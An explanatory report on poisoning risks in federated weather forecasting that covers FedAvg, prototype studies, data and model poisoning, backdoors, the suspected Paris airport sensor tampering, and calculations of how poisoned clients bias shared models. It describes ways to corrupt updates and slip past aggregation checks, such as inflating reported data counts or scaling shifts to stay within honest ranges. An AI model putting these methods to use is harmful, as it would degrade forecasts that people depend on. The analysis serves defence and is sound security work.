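# Security risks of federated learning for weather and climate forecasting

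## Federated learning and its use in weather forecasting

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a coordinator. The coordinator merges the copies and returns the result, while the data stay with their owners. Researchers have tried it for forecasting rain, temperature and floods. The clients may be national weather services, universities, private radar operators or single weather stations.

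The same arrangement creates a security problem. The coordinator cannot check the training data because it cannot see them, and any effect one client's data have on the shared model reaches every other client. A single corrupted archive could therefore worsen forecasts in regions whose own data are sound. The extent of the risk depends on how the coordinator merges the clients' copies of the model, what data the model learns from, how much the regions differ, and whether anyone has good reason to run such a federation.

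### One round of training

Suppose three weather services, A, B and C, want to train a shared model to forecast tomorrow's temperature. A's archive holds 60,000 training examples, B's holds 30,000 and C's holds 10,000. They agree on a model design, and a coordinator (which could be one of the three or a university) sets the starting values of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a forecast. Each training round then works as follows.

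1. The coordinator sends the current parameters to A, B and C.
2. Each service trains the model on its own archive for a fixed number of passes. The parameters shift, in each case towards values that suit the local weather.
3. Each service sends back its new parameters, with the number of examples behind them.
4. The coordinator combines the three sets into one, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

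The encyclopedia entry *Federated Weather Modeling on Sensor Data* (Chen and Long, 2026) describes the same cycle with individual weather stations as the clients. A federation of a few known institutions is called cross-silo, and one of very many phones or sensors is called cross-device.

The usual rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It averages the clients' parameters and lets each client count in proportion to its data:

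w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters that client k sends, nₖ for the number of its training examples and n for the total across all clients. If local training leaves one parameter at 0.80 in A, 0.90 in B and 1.40 in C, the shared value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.40 = 0.89. A plain average, which some federations use, would give 1.03, so C's influence depends a good deal on the choice of rule. Neither rule limits that influence. If C had sent 11.40, the weighted average would have been 1.89. Robust aggregation is a family of rules designed to prevent this by limiting the influence of extreme updates.

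### What the model learns from

Conventional forecasting solves the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step. A data-driven model instead learns to predict future fields from examples of past fields and the fields that followed, where a field is a map of some quantity on a grid. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) give a model two maps of European temperatures three hours apart and train it to predict the map three hours later. A later section covers this experiment. During training, the computer compares the model's prediction with the archived map for that hour, called the target, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. Training has no other measure of correctness, so if every target map is two degrees too cold, a model that forecasts two degrees too cold gets a perfect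 score.

Three measures of error are common in this field. Suppose the forecasts for one town have errors (forecast minus truth) of −1, −2 and −3 °C on three successive days.

- The mean bias is the average error, here −2 °C. Negative means too cold.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors: (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.67. Training usually minimises this number.
- The root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root, about 2.16 °C, which puts the figure back into degrees.

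The MSE equals the squared mean bias plus the variance of the errors, in this case 4 + 0.67. RMSE alone therefore does not distinguish a biased forecast from an unbiased but noisy one. Another forecast could miss by 2.16 °C every day, too warm as often as too cold, and have the same RMSE with a mean bias of zero.

Target maps often come from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Thermometers are close together in some places and missing in others, so their readings alone don't provide a complete map. Forecasting centres fill the gaps through data assimilation. They start from a physical model's prediction of the state of the atmosphere, compare each new observation with that prediction and with other observations, and correct the map according to how much they trust each source. Weather services use data assimilation to set the starting state of every new forecast, and a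 reanalysis applies it to years of archived observations. The Copernicus European Regional Reanalysis (CERRA), the source of the maps that Chichifoi and colleagues used, has a grid spacing of 5.5 km and a new analysis every three hours.

### Why regional data differ

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that training examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. Regional weather data are non-IID because their distributions differ from client to client. For example, a January reading of −15 °C is ordinary in northern Finland but almost certainly faulty on the coast of Sicily.

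Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Castrillo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Personalized Federated Learning for improving radar based precipitation nowcasting on heterogeneous areas*. They cut the images of one rain radar into four quadrants, trained the same network separately on each quadrant for ten passes, and compared the resulting parameters. The distance between any two sets was 61% to 66% of their average size. They note that part of this difference is an artefact, because the radar's information sits near the centre of the full image, which puts the rain in a different corner of each quadrant. The quadrants were also neighbouring areas covered by a single instrument, whereas real federations would add different instruments and climates.

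Such differences mean that an average of the local models may not work well for any client, which is why many researchers replace or extend FedAvg. In a master's thesis, *Towards Using Federated Learning to Improve Generalization in Weather Forecasting*, Nanda Assobjio (2024) split global data into the northern hemisphere, the tropics and the southern hemisphere, and found that SCAFFOLD, a rule that corrects for clients drifting apart, forecast more accurately than plain FedAvg on this uneven data. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that the differences also make dishonest updates harder to detect, since a coordinator who sees only parameters expects them to vary between honest clients.

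### Reasons to federate, and the case for pooling the data

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets rules for how its 193 member states and territories exchange weather data. Under its unified data policy (WMO, 2021), members "shall" provide core data free and without restriction, and "should" provide recommended data, to which they may attach conditions. For weather, core data include observations from the Global Basic Observing Network, and recommended data include those from the denser regional network. The policy also acknowledges the right of governments to choose how and to what extent they release data.

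In answers to common questions issued a few months before the vote, WMO (2021) called members' application of the policy then in force highly inconsistent. It also explained that the duty to share core data applies to what the public sector acquires, and that recommended data may carry licences or fees. As a result, a good deal of data is not openly shared. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues point to the growing number of private radars, whose owners often treat the data as property, and Chen and Long point to stations in sensitive locations, whose readings cannot easily be sent to a central server.

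Data volume is another reason to use federated learning, even where everyone is willing to share. High-resolution radars produce large archives that take time and network capacity to move. Federated training also uses network capacity, because clients send model parameters in every round. With a model of about 5.3 million parameters, at four bytes each, each client sends about 21 megabytes per round. That is trivial for a national weather service but may not be for a battery-powered station.

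However, much weather data is already open, so anyone can use it to train models centrally. WMO's core tier includes reanalysis fields from its designated centres as well as observations, and under the same policy WMO asks members to give public researchers free access to recommended data for non-commercial work. Open collections also exist for rain radar, where proprietary data are common. *A curated UK rain radar data set* (2025) provides high-resolution examples for training and testing short-range rain forecasts.

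Federated learning lets institutions keep their historical archives at home during training, but they still need to exchange the live observations that a forecast starts from, because weather crosses borders. WMO compares the starting state of a global forecast to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces lie in many countries and must be brought together before anyone can see the picture. The case for federated learning therefore looks strongest for private radars, restricted stations and archives too large to move. It looks rather weak for global temperature forecasts, because open reanalyses are already available.

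### Prototypes and their results

The radar study by Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues applied federated learning to nowcasting, the forecasting of rain over the next minutes or hours. The data came from a radar on the Czech–Slovak border, covered April to July 2016, and were split by quadrant among four simulated clients. The model used three successive radar images to predict the water content of the air five minutes later. Each client had between 4,022 and 4,457 training examples, so each had a weight of about a quarter in the average. Training ran for ten rounds, each with ten passes through the data.

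The researchers compared this federated model with a classical method that tracks radar echoes from one image to the next, and with a separate network for each quadrant. They also tested a variant, adapFL, that runs nine federated rounds and then gives each client ten final passes on its own data. The mean squared errors on later, unseen images were these:

| Quadrant | Echo tracking | Own data only | Federated | Federated, then own data (adapFL) |
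|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2306 | 0.1399 | 0.2000 | 0.1352 |
| 2 | 0.1756 | 0.1057 | 0.1612 | 0.1005 |
| 3 | 0.2235 | 0.1220 | 0.1286 | 0.1082 |
| 4 | 0.1095 | 0.0852 | 0.0958 | 0.0815 |

By this measure, every client would have done better training alone than using the plain federated model. Clients benefited from cooperating only when they further trained the federated model on their own data, and the gain over training alone was between 3% and 11%. Chichifoi and colleagues cite the study as showing that federated training beat centralised training, but it did not include a model trained on the pooled data of all four quadrants, so it cannot show which is better.

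Chen, Long and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney designed MetePFL for cheap sensors (*Prompt Federated Learning for Weather Forecasting*, 2023). They first train a large model on part of the data and then freeze it. Each client then adjusts only a small set of extra parameters, called prompts, which adapt the frozen model to local conditions. The clients therefore exchange 77,595 parameters, 2.38% of the total. The researchers tested MetePFL on three NASA datasets with 88, 525 and 238 devices. A tenth or a fifth of the devices took part in each of 20 rounds.

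On all three datasets, MetePFL had a lower RMSE than ordinary federated training but a higher one than the best centrally trained model. For surface temperature, the best central model had an RMSE of 0.214, against 0.569 for MetePFL. The gap was narrower for precipitation (0.543 against 0.605), where MetePFL even beat a centrally trained Transformer, the type of network it builds on. *Federated Prompt Learning for Weather Foundation Models on Devices* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up system, FedPoD, which groups clients with similar data. FedPoD had an RMSE of 37.6, against 51.2 for a FedAvg model trained from scratch, and trained about 160,000 parameters instead of 5.3 million. Chen and Long acknowledge that both systems need a pre-trained model, so somebody must already have gathered a fair amount of data in one place.

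A more recent test was more favourable to federated learning than the Sydney results. For *Leveraging Federated Learning for Generative Precipitation Nowcasting in Diverse U.S. Climate Regions*, Xu, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) used radar data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for seven areas, each about 333 km across. They trained one copy of an existing rain model, DGMR, with FedAvg for 100 rounds and a second copy on the pooled data with the same training budget. The federated copy performed about as well as the pooled one. It could do better when the training history was short, and the two converged as the history grew towards 48 months. All seven clients were large and took part in every round, which is an easier case than hundreds of sensors that are absent from most rounds and may explain part of the difference from Sydney. The source is a conference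 poster, and its conclusions are more general than a full paper's would be.

All these federations were simulated on existing data. *Federated Learning for Distributed Weather Forecasting* (Di Vicino, Fiorillo and colleagues) used about 20,000 hourly records from real stations at four sites in and around Naples, but the training ran on one cloud cluster, where each of two machines simulated two clients. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) set up the Czech–Slovak radar case on a European research platform with proper client authentication. The platform stored the images centrally, and the finished models went online for prototyping and evaluation.

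None of these projects is an operational forecast service. Chen and Long survey applications up to 2026 and name no national or international weather service that runs a federated model operationally, though one may exist without appearing in the literature. Judging by published work, these security risks apply to a technology still at the prototype stage.

### Climate work

Weather forecasting predicts the state of the atmosphere from minutes to roughly two weeks ahead. Climate work covers longer periods and deals with statistics. For instance, a seasonal forecast gives the odds that next summer will be warmer than usual. A climate model simulates decades, sometimes using machine-learned components for processes, such as cloud formation, that are too small for the model's grid to resolve.

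Federated learning has hardly been applied to seasonal forecasting or climate modelling. The survey by Chen and Long contains no federated seasonal forecast and no federated component of a climate model. The closest work it covers concerns floods, including a system that combines models from 18 weather stations to produce five-day flood warnings. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues mention their earlier study of chlorophyll in two tributaries of the Thames, but that study concerns water quality. Federated weather papers often mention climate, mostly as motivation. The MetePFL paper, for example, opens with global climate change but forecasts 15 hourly steps ahead. For now, the effects of a poisoned federation on a seasonal forecast or climate model can only be inferred by analogy with weather forecasting.

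### Ways of corrupting the shared model

Security researchers classify attacks by where the corruption enters. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data but not the later steps. If someone lowered all the target temperatures in service C's archive by two degrees, C would train its model correctly and send the true result to the coordinator, but the model would forecast temperatures that are too low, and C's staff might not know.

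Model poisoning happens later in the round. C trains normally on a sound archive, but the attacker changes the parameters before they go to the coordinator, for example by enlarging the shift that training produced. This requires control of C's software or its connection, whereas data poisoning may require only access to an archive or to the instruments that feed it.

An attacker can use either route to plant a backdoor, which makes the model forecast normally until a chosen condition occurs and then fail in a chosen way. A backdoored temperature model might be accurate all year except under a strong easterly wind in winter, when it forecasts five degrees too warm. Such days are rare, so these errors would barely change the yearly RMSE.

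## Who could poison a shared forecasting model, and what tampering has been recorded

An attacker can reach a federated forecasting model through the sensors that supply a client's data, the client's archive, its training software, its link to the coordinator's server, or the server itself. Sensors are usually the easiest to reach but give the least control over the model, while the server gives complete control and is probably the hardest to reach.

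Security researchers describe possible attacks with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sets out a threat model for federated learning in general, and much of it applies to weather forecasting.

### Five points of access

Someone can falsify weather readings by tampering with a thermometer or rain gauge, or by warming the air around a thermometer. They need to know where the instrument is and, for a bet or an insurance claim, when its reading counts. They can do this without understanding machine learning, and may not know that a federation exists. The station's operator is the most likely to notice, because the readings will differ from those at neighbouring stations or change faster than air temperature normally does.

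However, a single sensor has little influence on a trained model. If an archive holds a target map for every three hours, a year has 2,920 maps. Two readings that are 4 and 5 °C too high would raise the year's average at the sensor's location by about 0.003 °C, and only if they passed the archive's quality control. To harm the model through sensors, someone would have to falsify readings for months or at many stations, which would give operators many more chances to notice.

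Anyone who can write to an institution's archive can alter years of data at once, including the target maps that define a correct forecast. They need to know the file format and which quantity the model predicts, but not the model's design or parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "nobox" knowledge. If an attacker adds the same amount to every value, the change is hard to see because the maps still show plausible weather, with cold mountains and mild coasts in the right places. Only the institution's own staff could find it, by comparing the archive with an independent record such as the original station readings or an open reanalysis.

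An attacker who controls the training software can leave the archive intact and change the update instead. The server sends out the current shared model every round, so the attacker can also see it and adjust the attack as training proceeds. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that model poisoning is potentially more harmful than data poisoning because editing the update directly can change the model's parameters in ways that training on valid data never could.

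The software also reports the number of training examples, which sets the client's weight in FedAvg. If service C's software reported 90,000 examples instead of the true 10,000, C's weight in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 50%. Auditors would find nothing wrong with C's maps, but C's IT staff might notice an altered program or an unexplained login, or get a different result when they repeat the training on another machine.

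If the link between client and server lacks authentication, an intruder who knows something about the message format and the model's design could replace a client's parameters in transit or pose as the client. The client could discover the swap by comparing what it sent with what the server received. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a working system already guards against standard attacks of this sort, including Sybil attacks, in which one person registers many false clients. That assumption seems reasonable for a few institutions that know each other, and the AI4EOSC radar prototype did authenticate its clients.

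Whoever controls the server can change how much each client counts in the average, replace the shared model or send different versions to different clients. They also run the aggregation rule, so they don't have to get past it. Most research on poisoning studies dishonest clients and assumes the server is honest. Clients would notice a corrupted model only if they tested it on their own recent observations or compared their copies. If a member also acts as coordinator, the same administrators may run its archive and the server, and a single intrusion could reach both.

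### What an attacker might want

An attacker may want to make forecasts worse in general, push them all in one direction, spoil them in one place, or make them fail under a chosen condition. These attacks affect the usual error measures differently. Suppose an untampered model has no mean bias and an RMSE of 1.5 °C, and each attack adds an independent error to its forecasts.

| Aim | Example of the added error | Mean bias (°C) | RMSE (°C) |
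|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0 | 1.50 |
| General damage | Random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C | 0 | 2.50 |
| Constant bias | 2 °C too cold everywhere | −2.00 | 2.50 |
| Local error | 10 °C too warm in 1% of the area | +0.10 | 1.80 |
| Conditional fault | 5 °C too warm on 1% of days | +0.05 | 1.58 |

General damage and a constant bias differ here only in the mean bias. The local error is modest in both averages but would be obvious on a map of errors by location. The conditional fault is the hardest to find because it raises the RMSE by 0.08 °C, which could be mistaken for ordinary year-to-year variation in the weather. An analyst would have to sort the errors by the right weather condition to see it.

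Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which try to cause any error on any input and are called general damage here. They suggest that a dishonest company could gain an advantage by using such an attack to make a competitor's service slightly worse. Their examples are all classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A constant temperature bias doesn't quite fit their scheme, because it affects every input, as an untargeted attack does, but the attacker chooses the error.

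They also argue that general damage can go unnoticed for a long time. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have had 85%, because it has no reliable benchmark. Weather services can detect such damage more easily because they can measure the true temperature within hours. A service that checks its forecasts against sound thermometers would soon see a bias of 2 °C, but a test on a held-back part of the corrupted training archive would miss it.

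### Faulty and malicious archives

If service C's archive is 2 °C too cold throughout, the cause may be an intruder or a calibration mistake. The data are the same either way, so the server receives the same update, apart from random variation in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the general point that, for detection, an untargeted attack is no different from a Byzantine failure, in which a component breaks and sends out arbitrary values.

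A federation therefore has a reason to limit the influence of unusual updates even if nobody ever attacks it, because the same limit would reduce the damage from a badly calibrated archive. But the coordinator can't tell from the update whether C has a technical fault or someone has tampered with it. Evidence of that has to come from C itself, for example from its access logs or an inspection of its instruments.

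Unlike a calibration error, an attacker can adapt, choosing a shift small enough to stay within the range of honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed their test attacks this way, fitting the strength of each one to the aggregation rule it was tested against. A rule that catches every accidental fault in an archive may therefore still miss a deliberate attack.

### The dispute over realism

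Much of the early research on poisoning assumed very strong attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of attacks on a model's overall performance assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. For a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They argued that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of phones and control the software on at most 0.01%.

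Attacks at these levels did limited harm to accuracy on standard classification tasks. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the federated model was 86.6% accurate with plain averaging and no attack. Data poisoning on 0.1% of clients reduced this to 85.1%, and model poisoning on 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of the clients.

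Their conclusion was stronger for cross-silo federations. They simulated 50 institutions that all took part in every round, each with data from many users, as a bank has data from many customers. A small percentage of the users supplied wrongly labelled data, each contributing up to 100 times as much as an average user. The poisoning had no effect whether these users were spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. This was true even with plain averaging, because there was far more honest data than false data.

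The result probably holds for the closest weather equivalent, tampering with a few stations in a large network. It applies less well to an archive that someone has altered throughout. In a federation of nine institutions of equal weight, one such archive makes up 11% of the training data, about a hundred times the share the researchers considered realistic for phones. Chichifoi and colleagues found that a single poisoned client could shift shared temperature forecasts.

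The type of error also differs. Anyone who inspects the data can see that a label is wrong, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that institutions might find and remove such examples. They did not test poisoned data that would pass inspection, leaving it for future work. A temperature map that is 2 °C too cold fits better in that untested group.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is impractical in cross-silo federations, but they offer no experiment to support this. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay there for the whole of training, whereas typical data breaches are brief and only steal information. They add that contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and a member who cheated would risk a lawsuit or criminal charges.

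The argument is persuasive for a federation of national weather services. It is less persuasive for one that includes small university groups, private radar operators or volunteer-run stations, whose systems may have no full-time administrator. Contracts also deter only members, not outsiders. If the argument is wrong, the consequences could be serious because, according to the same paper, a single client that sends a sufficiently enlarged update can ruin a model that combines updates by plain averaging.

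More recent work supports the sceptical view of attacks on phones. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six backdoor attacks under idealised and practical conditions. The practical setup had 100 simulated clients with uneven data, devices of different speeds and unreliable connections. The server chose ten clients at random in each round, and between 1% and 10% of all clients were malicious. The researchers measured success over the last tenth of the training rounds, so that a brief peak would not count as a working attack.

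Several attacks worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but under practical ones the outcome depended on the attack and the data. One attack remained effective on Texas100, a tabular dataset, while three others mostly failed. An attack called DBA briefly did well on Purchase100, another tabular dataset, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which would have revealed the attack. Several attacks still succeeded on photographs and text. Chen and colleagues left out their results on general damage because those results were incomplete, so the measured findings cover only backdoors.

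Random selection explains part of the gap. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, a given client has a 0.001% chance of being picked in five specific rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would need to control about 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% certain of having at least four among the ten picked.

A federation of a few institutions is less protected from a malicious member than a large network of phones. Suppose one phone in 100 is malicious and ten are chosen per round. That phone takes part in a tenth of the rounds and counts for a tenth of the average when it does, so its long-run share is 1%. One malicious institution among nine takes part in every round and counts for 11% each time. Its connection is also reliable, so it doesn't drop out as phones do. A malicious client's share of the average seems to matter more than the selection of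 clients, because when Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number chosen per round, the harm hardly changed, except for model poisoning against plain averaging.

Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, 11 of which have no stated protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, include robust aggregation rules. FATE, the platform of the Chinese bank WeBank, uses FedAvg and has no stated protection, although banks are a standard example of cross-silo clients. A group of weather services that adopted one of the 11 unprotected platforms would probably have to add its own safeguards.

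The two papers give good reason to doubt predictions of disastrous poisoning that assume a quarter or half of all clients are malicious. Neither paper tested the case that matters most for weather, a small federation in which one member's whole archive is wrong.

### The airport thermometer in Paris

The best-documented recent case of suspected tampering with weather data involves an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. The betting platform Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the reading jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, setting the day's high both times.

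On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, and then rose to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at around the same time. Warming air without adding water vapour lowers its relative humidity, so the drop is consistent with a heat source close to the sensor, though it doesn't identify one.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous Polymarket user won $21,398 by betting on a high of 22 °C that day. Euronews (2026) reports that one user made almost €30,000 from bets that the temperature on 6 April would exceed 21 °C, when the consensus was 18 °C. Station data in Insurance Journal show the second jump on 15 April, but Euronews dates it to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched its Paris bets to Le Bourget airport. The contracts for the days of the two jumps attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double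 the usual volume.

Traders and independent meteorologists on a French weather forum questioned the readings. So did Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France employee who heads the weather company HD Rain. His company certifies parametric insurance, which pays out when a measured condition occurs, without requiring proof of loss. HD Rain has clients at the airport, so Hallali was already watching that station closely.

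Météo-France's technicians then examined the data and inspected the station. In a statement to DL News, the agency cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and its analysis of the readings. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the agency filed a complaint with the air transport gendarmerie at Roissy for tampering with an automated data processing system, which it confirmed to CNN.

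Nobody has publicly established what made the readings rise. A story spread online that someone used a hair dryer, but Euronews describes it as unverified. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a lighter and a lucky coincidence as other possibilities. Météo-France declined to give further details, and the airport police declined to discuss the complaint. As of early December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have announced an arrest or a charge, so the tampering remains a well-supported suspicion.

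The case weakens the argument from contracts and professional maintenance, at least for data poisoning. Météo-France is a professional national service, and the station stood at France's busiest airport. If the suspicion is right, someone falsified its data without breaking into a computer. The tampering would also have put more than a bet at risk because, as Hallali points out, pilots and air traffic controllers use these readings for take-offs and landings. A person who falsifies a sensor's readings for money has no reason to care who else relies on them, and that could one day include an institution that trains a forecasting model on the data.

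People discovered the anomaly within weeks, partly because many had bet on this one thermometer's readings. Few other stations get so much attention. The evidence was minute-by-minute readings, the state of an instrument and a record of bets, none of which a federated server would have received.

People have also altered weather instruments for insurance money. The US Justice Department brought a case over Colorado rain gauges that were tampered with to obtain crop-insurance payments. Bettors have reportedly tried to change news coverage as well. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to alter a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

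The Paris and Colorado cases show that false weather readings can be worth money and that people who want them can reach the instruments. Neither case involved poisoning a federated model, and neither seems to have targeted any forecasting model.

### Weather betting as a motive

People have bet on the weather for centuries, but the sums have recently grown fast. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) cites a company press release in which the American exchange Kalshi said its climate and weather trading had grown 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually. Some markets now also take bets on wildfires and other extreme weather, according to *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026).

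The design of these bets makes small errors valuable. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes how Kalshi divides tomorrow's possible high in a city into narrow ranges, such as 82–83 °F, each with its own yes-or-no contract. A one-degree error can therefore decide who gets paid.

Exchanges and regulators have begun to respond. Kalshi will use data from The Weather Company to verify the outcomes of some of its weather markets. Gil says weather is much harder to trade on with inside information than other subjects, which is probably true, but someone who can alter the reading doesn't need inside information. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. It is unclear whether the airport case played any part in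 the order.

A bettor has much less reason to poison a forecasting model than to falsify the sensor that settles a bet. Someone could in principle make a public forecast wrong and then bet against the people who trusted it, but Crosier's results suggest that this would seldom be profitable. Crosier used five years of Kalshi data for seven American cities to compare the temperature implied by market prices with the leading public forecasts. The market was more accurate than the best single forecast, the US National Blend of Models, in six of the seven cities. Over all cities and days, the market's RMSE was about 10% lower than the National Blend's by the end of the first hour of trading.

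Prices did not react to new forecasts. From one update to the next, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. Traders evidently had other information, so an attacker who corrupted one public forecast would probably not move prices much. Markets with fewer traders, or in countries with fewer competing forecasts, may depend more on a single model.

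Businesses that act directly on forecasts are a more promising target. Crosier notes that one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can raise a city's electricity demand by hundreds of megawatts, and that arranging the supply a day ahead can save tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone who sells power at short notice would gain if forecasts for such days were consistently too cool.

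## What theory predicts about poisoned averages

In a plain average, a client that trains honestly on bad data has no more influence than its share of the weight. If nine clients count equally and one trains on an archive that is 2 K too cold, the shared forecasts should be about 0.2 K too cold. Robust aggregation can reduce the effect further, but its guarantees require an honest majority and weaken when the honest clients' data differ, as regional weather data do.

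The figures for nine weather clients below are original calculations from simple assumptions, not published results.

### A constant bias

Suppose nine clients share an unbiased temperature model, and training can change only an offset b added to every forecast. Clients with sound data get the lowest squared error at b = 0. If someone lowers all of a client's target temperatures by 2 K (2 °C), that client's best offset is −2 K. Chichifoi and colleagues used the same number of clients and the same shift in their experiment.

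If each client trains until it reaches its best offset, and m of the nine are poisoned, the plain average is

b = [m × (−2) + (9 − m) × 0] / 9 = −2m / 9

| Poisoned clients | Shared offset (K) | Added MSE (K²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| 5 | −1.11 | 1.23 |

The added MSE is the square of the offset. If the untampered model had an RMSE of 2 K, one poisoned client would raise it to 2.01 K and five to 2.29 K.

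A real network has far more than one adjustable number, which could make the damage smaller or larger than calculated. If the network can recognise the poisoned region from its input maps, for instance by its mountains, it could learn to forecast too cold only there. But averaging the parameters of neural networks is not the same as averaging their forecasts, so the combined model could be further off than calculated. The single offset is still a reasonable starting point, because the last layer of a forecasting network usually adds a constant to its output, and changing that constant is enough to fit targets that are all 2 K too cold.

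### Why more rounds do not raise the limit

Clients may not reach their best offset within one round. Suppose local training covers only a fraction a of the distance between the shared offset b and the client's own best offset tₖ. The client then returns b + a(tₖ − b), and the average becomes

new b = b + a(t̄ − b)

where t̄ is the average of the nine best offsets, or −2m/9. Each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to t̄, so the offset approaches that value without passing it. With one poisoned client and a = 0.5, the offset is −0.11 K after one round, −0.17 K after two and −0.19 K after three, and it levels off at −0.22 K. At that point the poisoned client is 1.78 K from its own best offset. The other eight are each 0.22 K from theirs, which also adds up to 1.78 K in the opposite direction. If the tampering stopped, the offset would return to 0 at the same pace.

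The limit rises with the poisoned client's weight. A client with a share p of the total weight can move the offset to −2p K, so one with half the weight can move it to −1 K.

Enlarging the update has a similar effect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes published attacks that multiply a client's shift before sending it. A client that multiplies its shift by four counts as four poisoned clients alongside eight sound ones. The offset then settles at −2 × 4/12 = −0.67 K, the same as with three ordinary poisoned clients out of nine. If training settles, this method cannot take the offset past −2 K, because the client's shift is zero at that point.

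Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client able to send arbitrary values can force any weighted average to any value, provided its weight is not zero and it knows what the others will send.

The limit also rises if the poisoned client trains more than the others in each round. If the sound clients cover 10% of the distance to their best offset in each round and the poisoned client covers 50%, the offset settles at −2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 8 × 0.1) = −0.77 K. An attacker could cause this by changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, both of which Zhang and colleagues list among the settings that attackers alter. It can also happen by accident, because a client with a large archive makes more adjustments in each pass, and data-weighted averaging also gives that client more weight.

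Even so, a single poisoned client would need about 94% of the combined influence to produce the mean bias of −1.88 K that Chichifoi and colleagues measured. This simple model, which treats all clients as equal, cannot explain that bias.

### A false hot patch

In the patch attack from the same experiment, the poisoned clients' targets contain a square of 20 × 20 points fixed at 318.18 K (45 °C). The patch covers 9.8% of the 64 × 64-point map. If the true temperature averages about 283 K (10 °C), both inside the patch and across the map, the false value is about 35.2 K too warm.

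The next model has one offset for the patch and another for the rest of the map. Inside the patch, a poisoned client learns an offset of +35.2 K and an unpoisoned client learns 0. The coordinator averages the clients' offsets as before.

| Poisoned clients | Error inside the patch (K) | Mean bias over the map (K) | Added MSE (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.9 | +0.38 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +11.7 | +1.15 | 13 |
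| 5 | +19.5 | +1.91 | 37 |

The added MSE is 9.8% of the squared error inside the patch. It therefore grows with the square of the number of poisoned clients, so five add 25 times as much MSE as one.

The error would also vary with the weather. A poisoned client whose model learned to forecast 318 K in the patch every time would add 5.6 K on a −5 °C day but only 1.7 K on a 30 °C day.

These figures depend heavily on whether the model can distinguish the patch from the rest of the map. If the model could learn only one offset for the whole map, a poisoned client would learn +3.4 K. One such client among nine would then raise all forecasts by 0.38 K and add 0.15 K² to the MSE, a tenth of the figure in the table. Convolutional networks, the type used in the experiment, apply the same filters across the whole map and get information about position mainly from its edges. Their results could plausibly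 fall anywhere between these two cases.

### Rules that limit extreme updates

To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards the same number from each end and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value for each parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines both rules and analyses how well they work.

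Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of corrupted ones that the rule should tolerate. For each client, the coordinator adds up the squared distances between its update and the n − f − 2 closest others. It then adopts the update with the lowest total, so only one client's update changes the shared model.

The next table applies the rules to nine values of a single parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values. Krum uses f = 1 in the first two rows and f = 3 in the others, which is the most it allows with nine clients.

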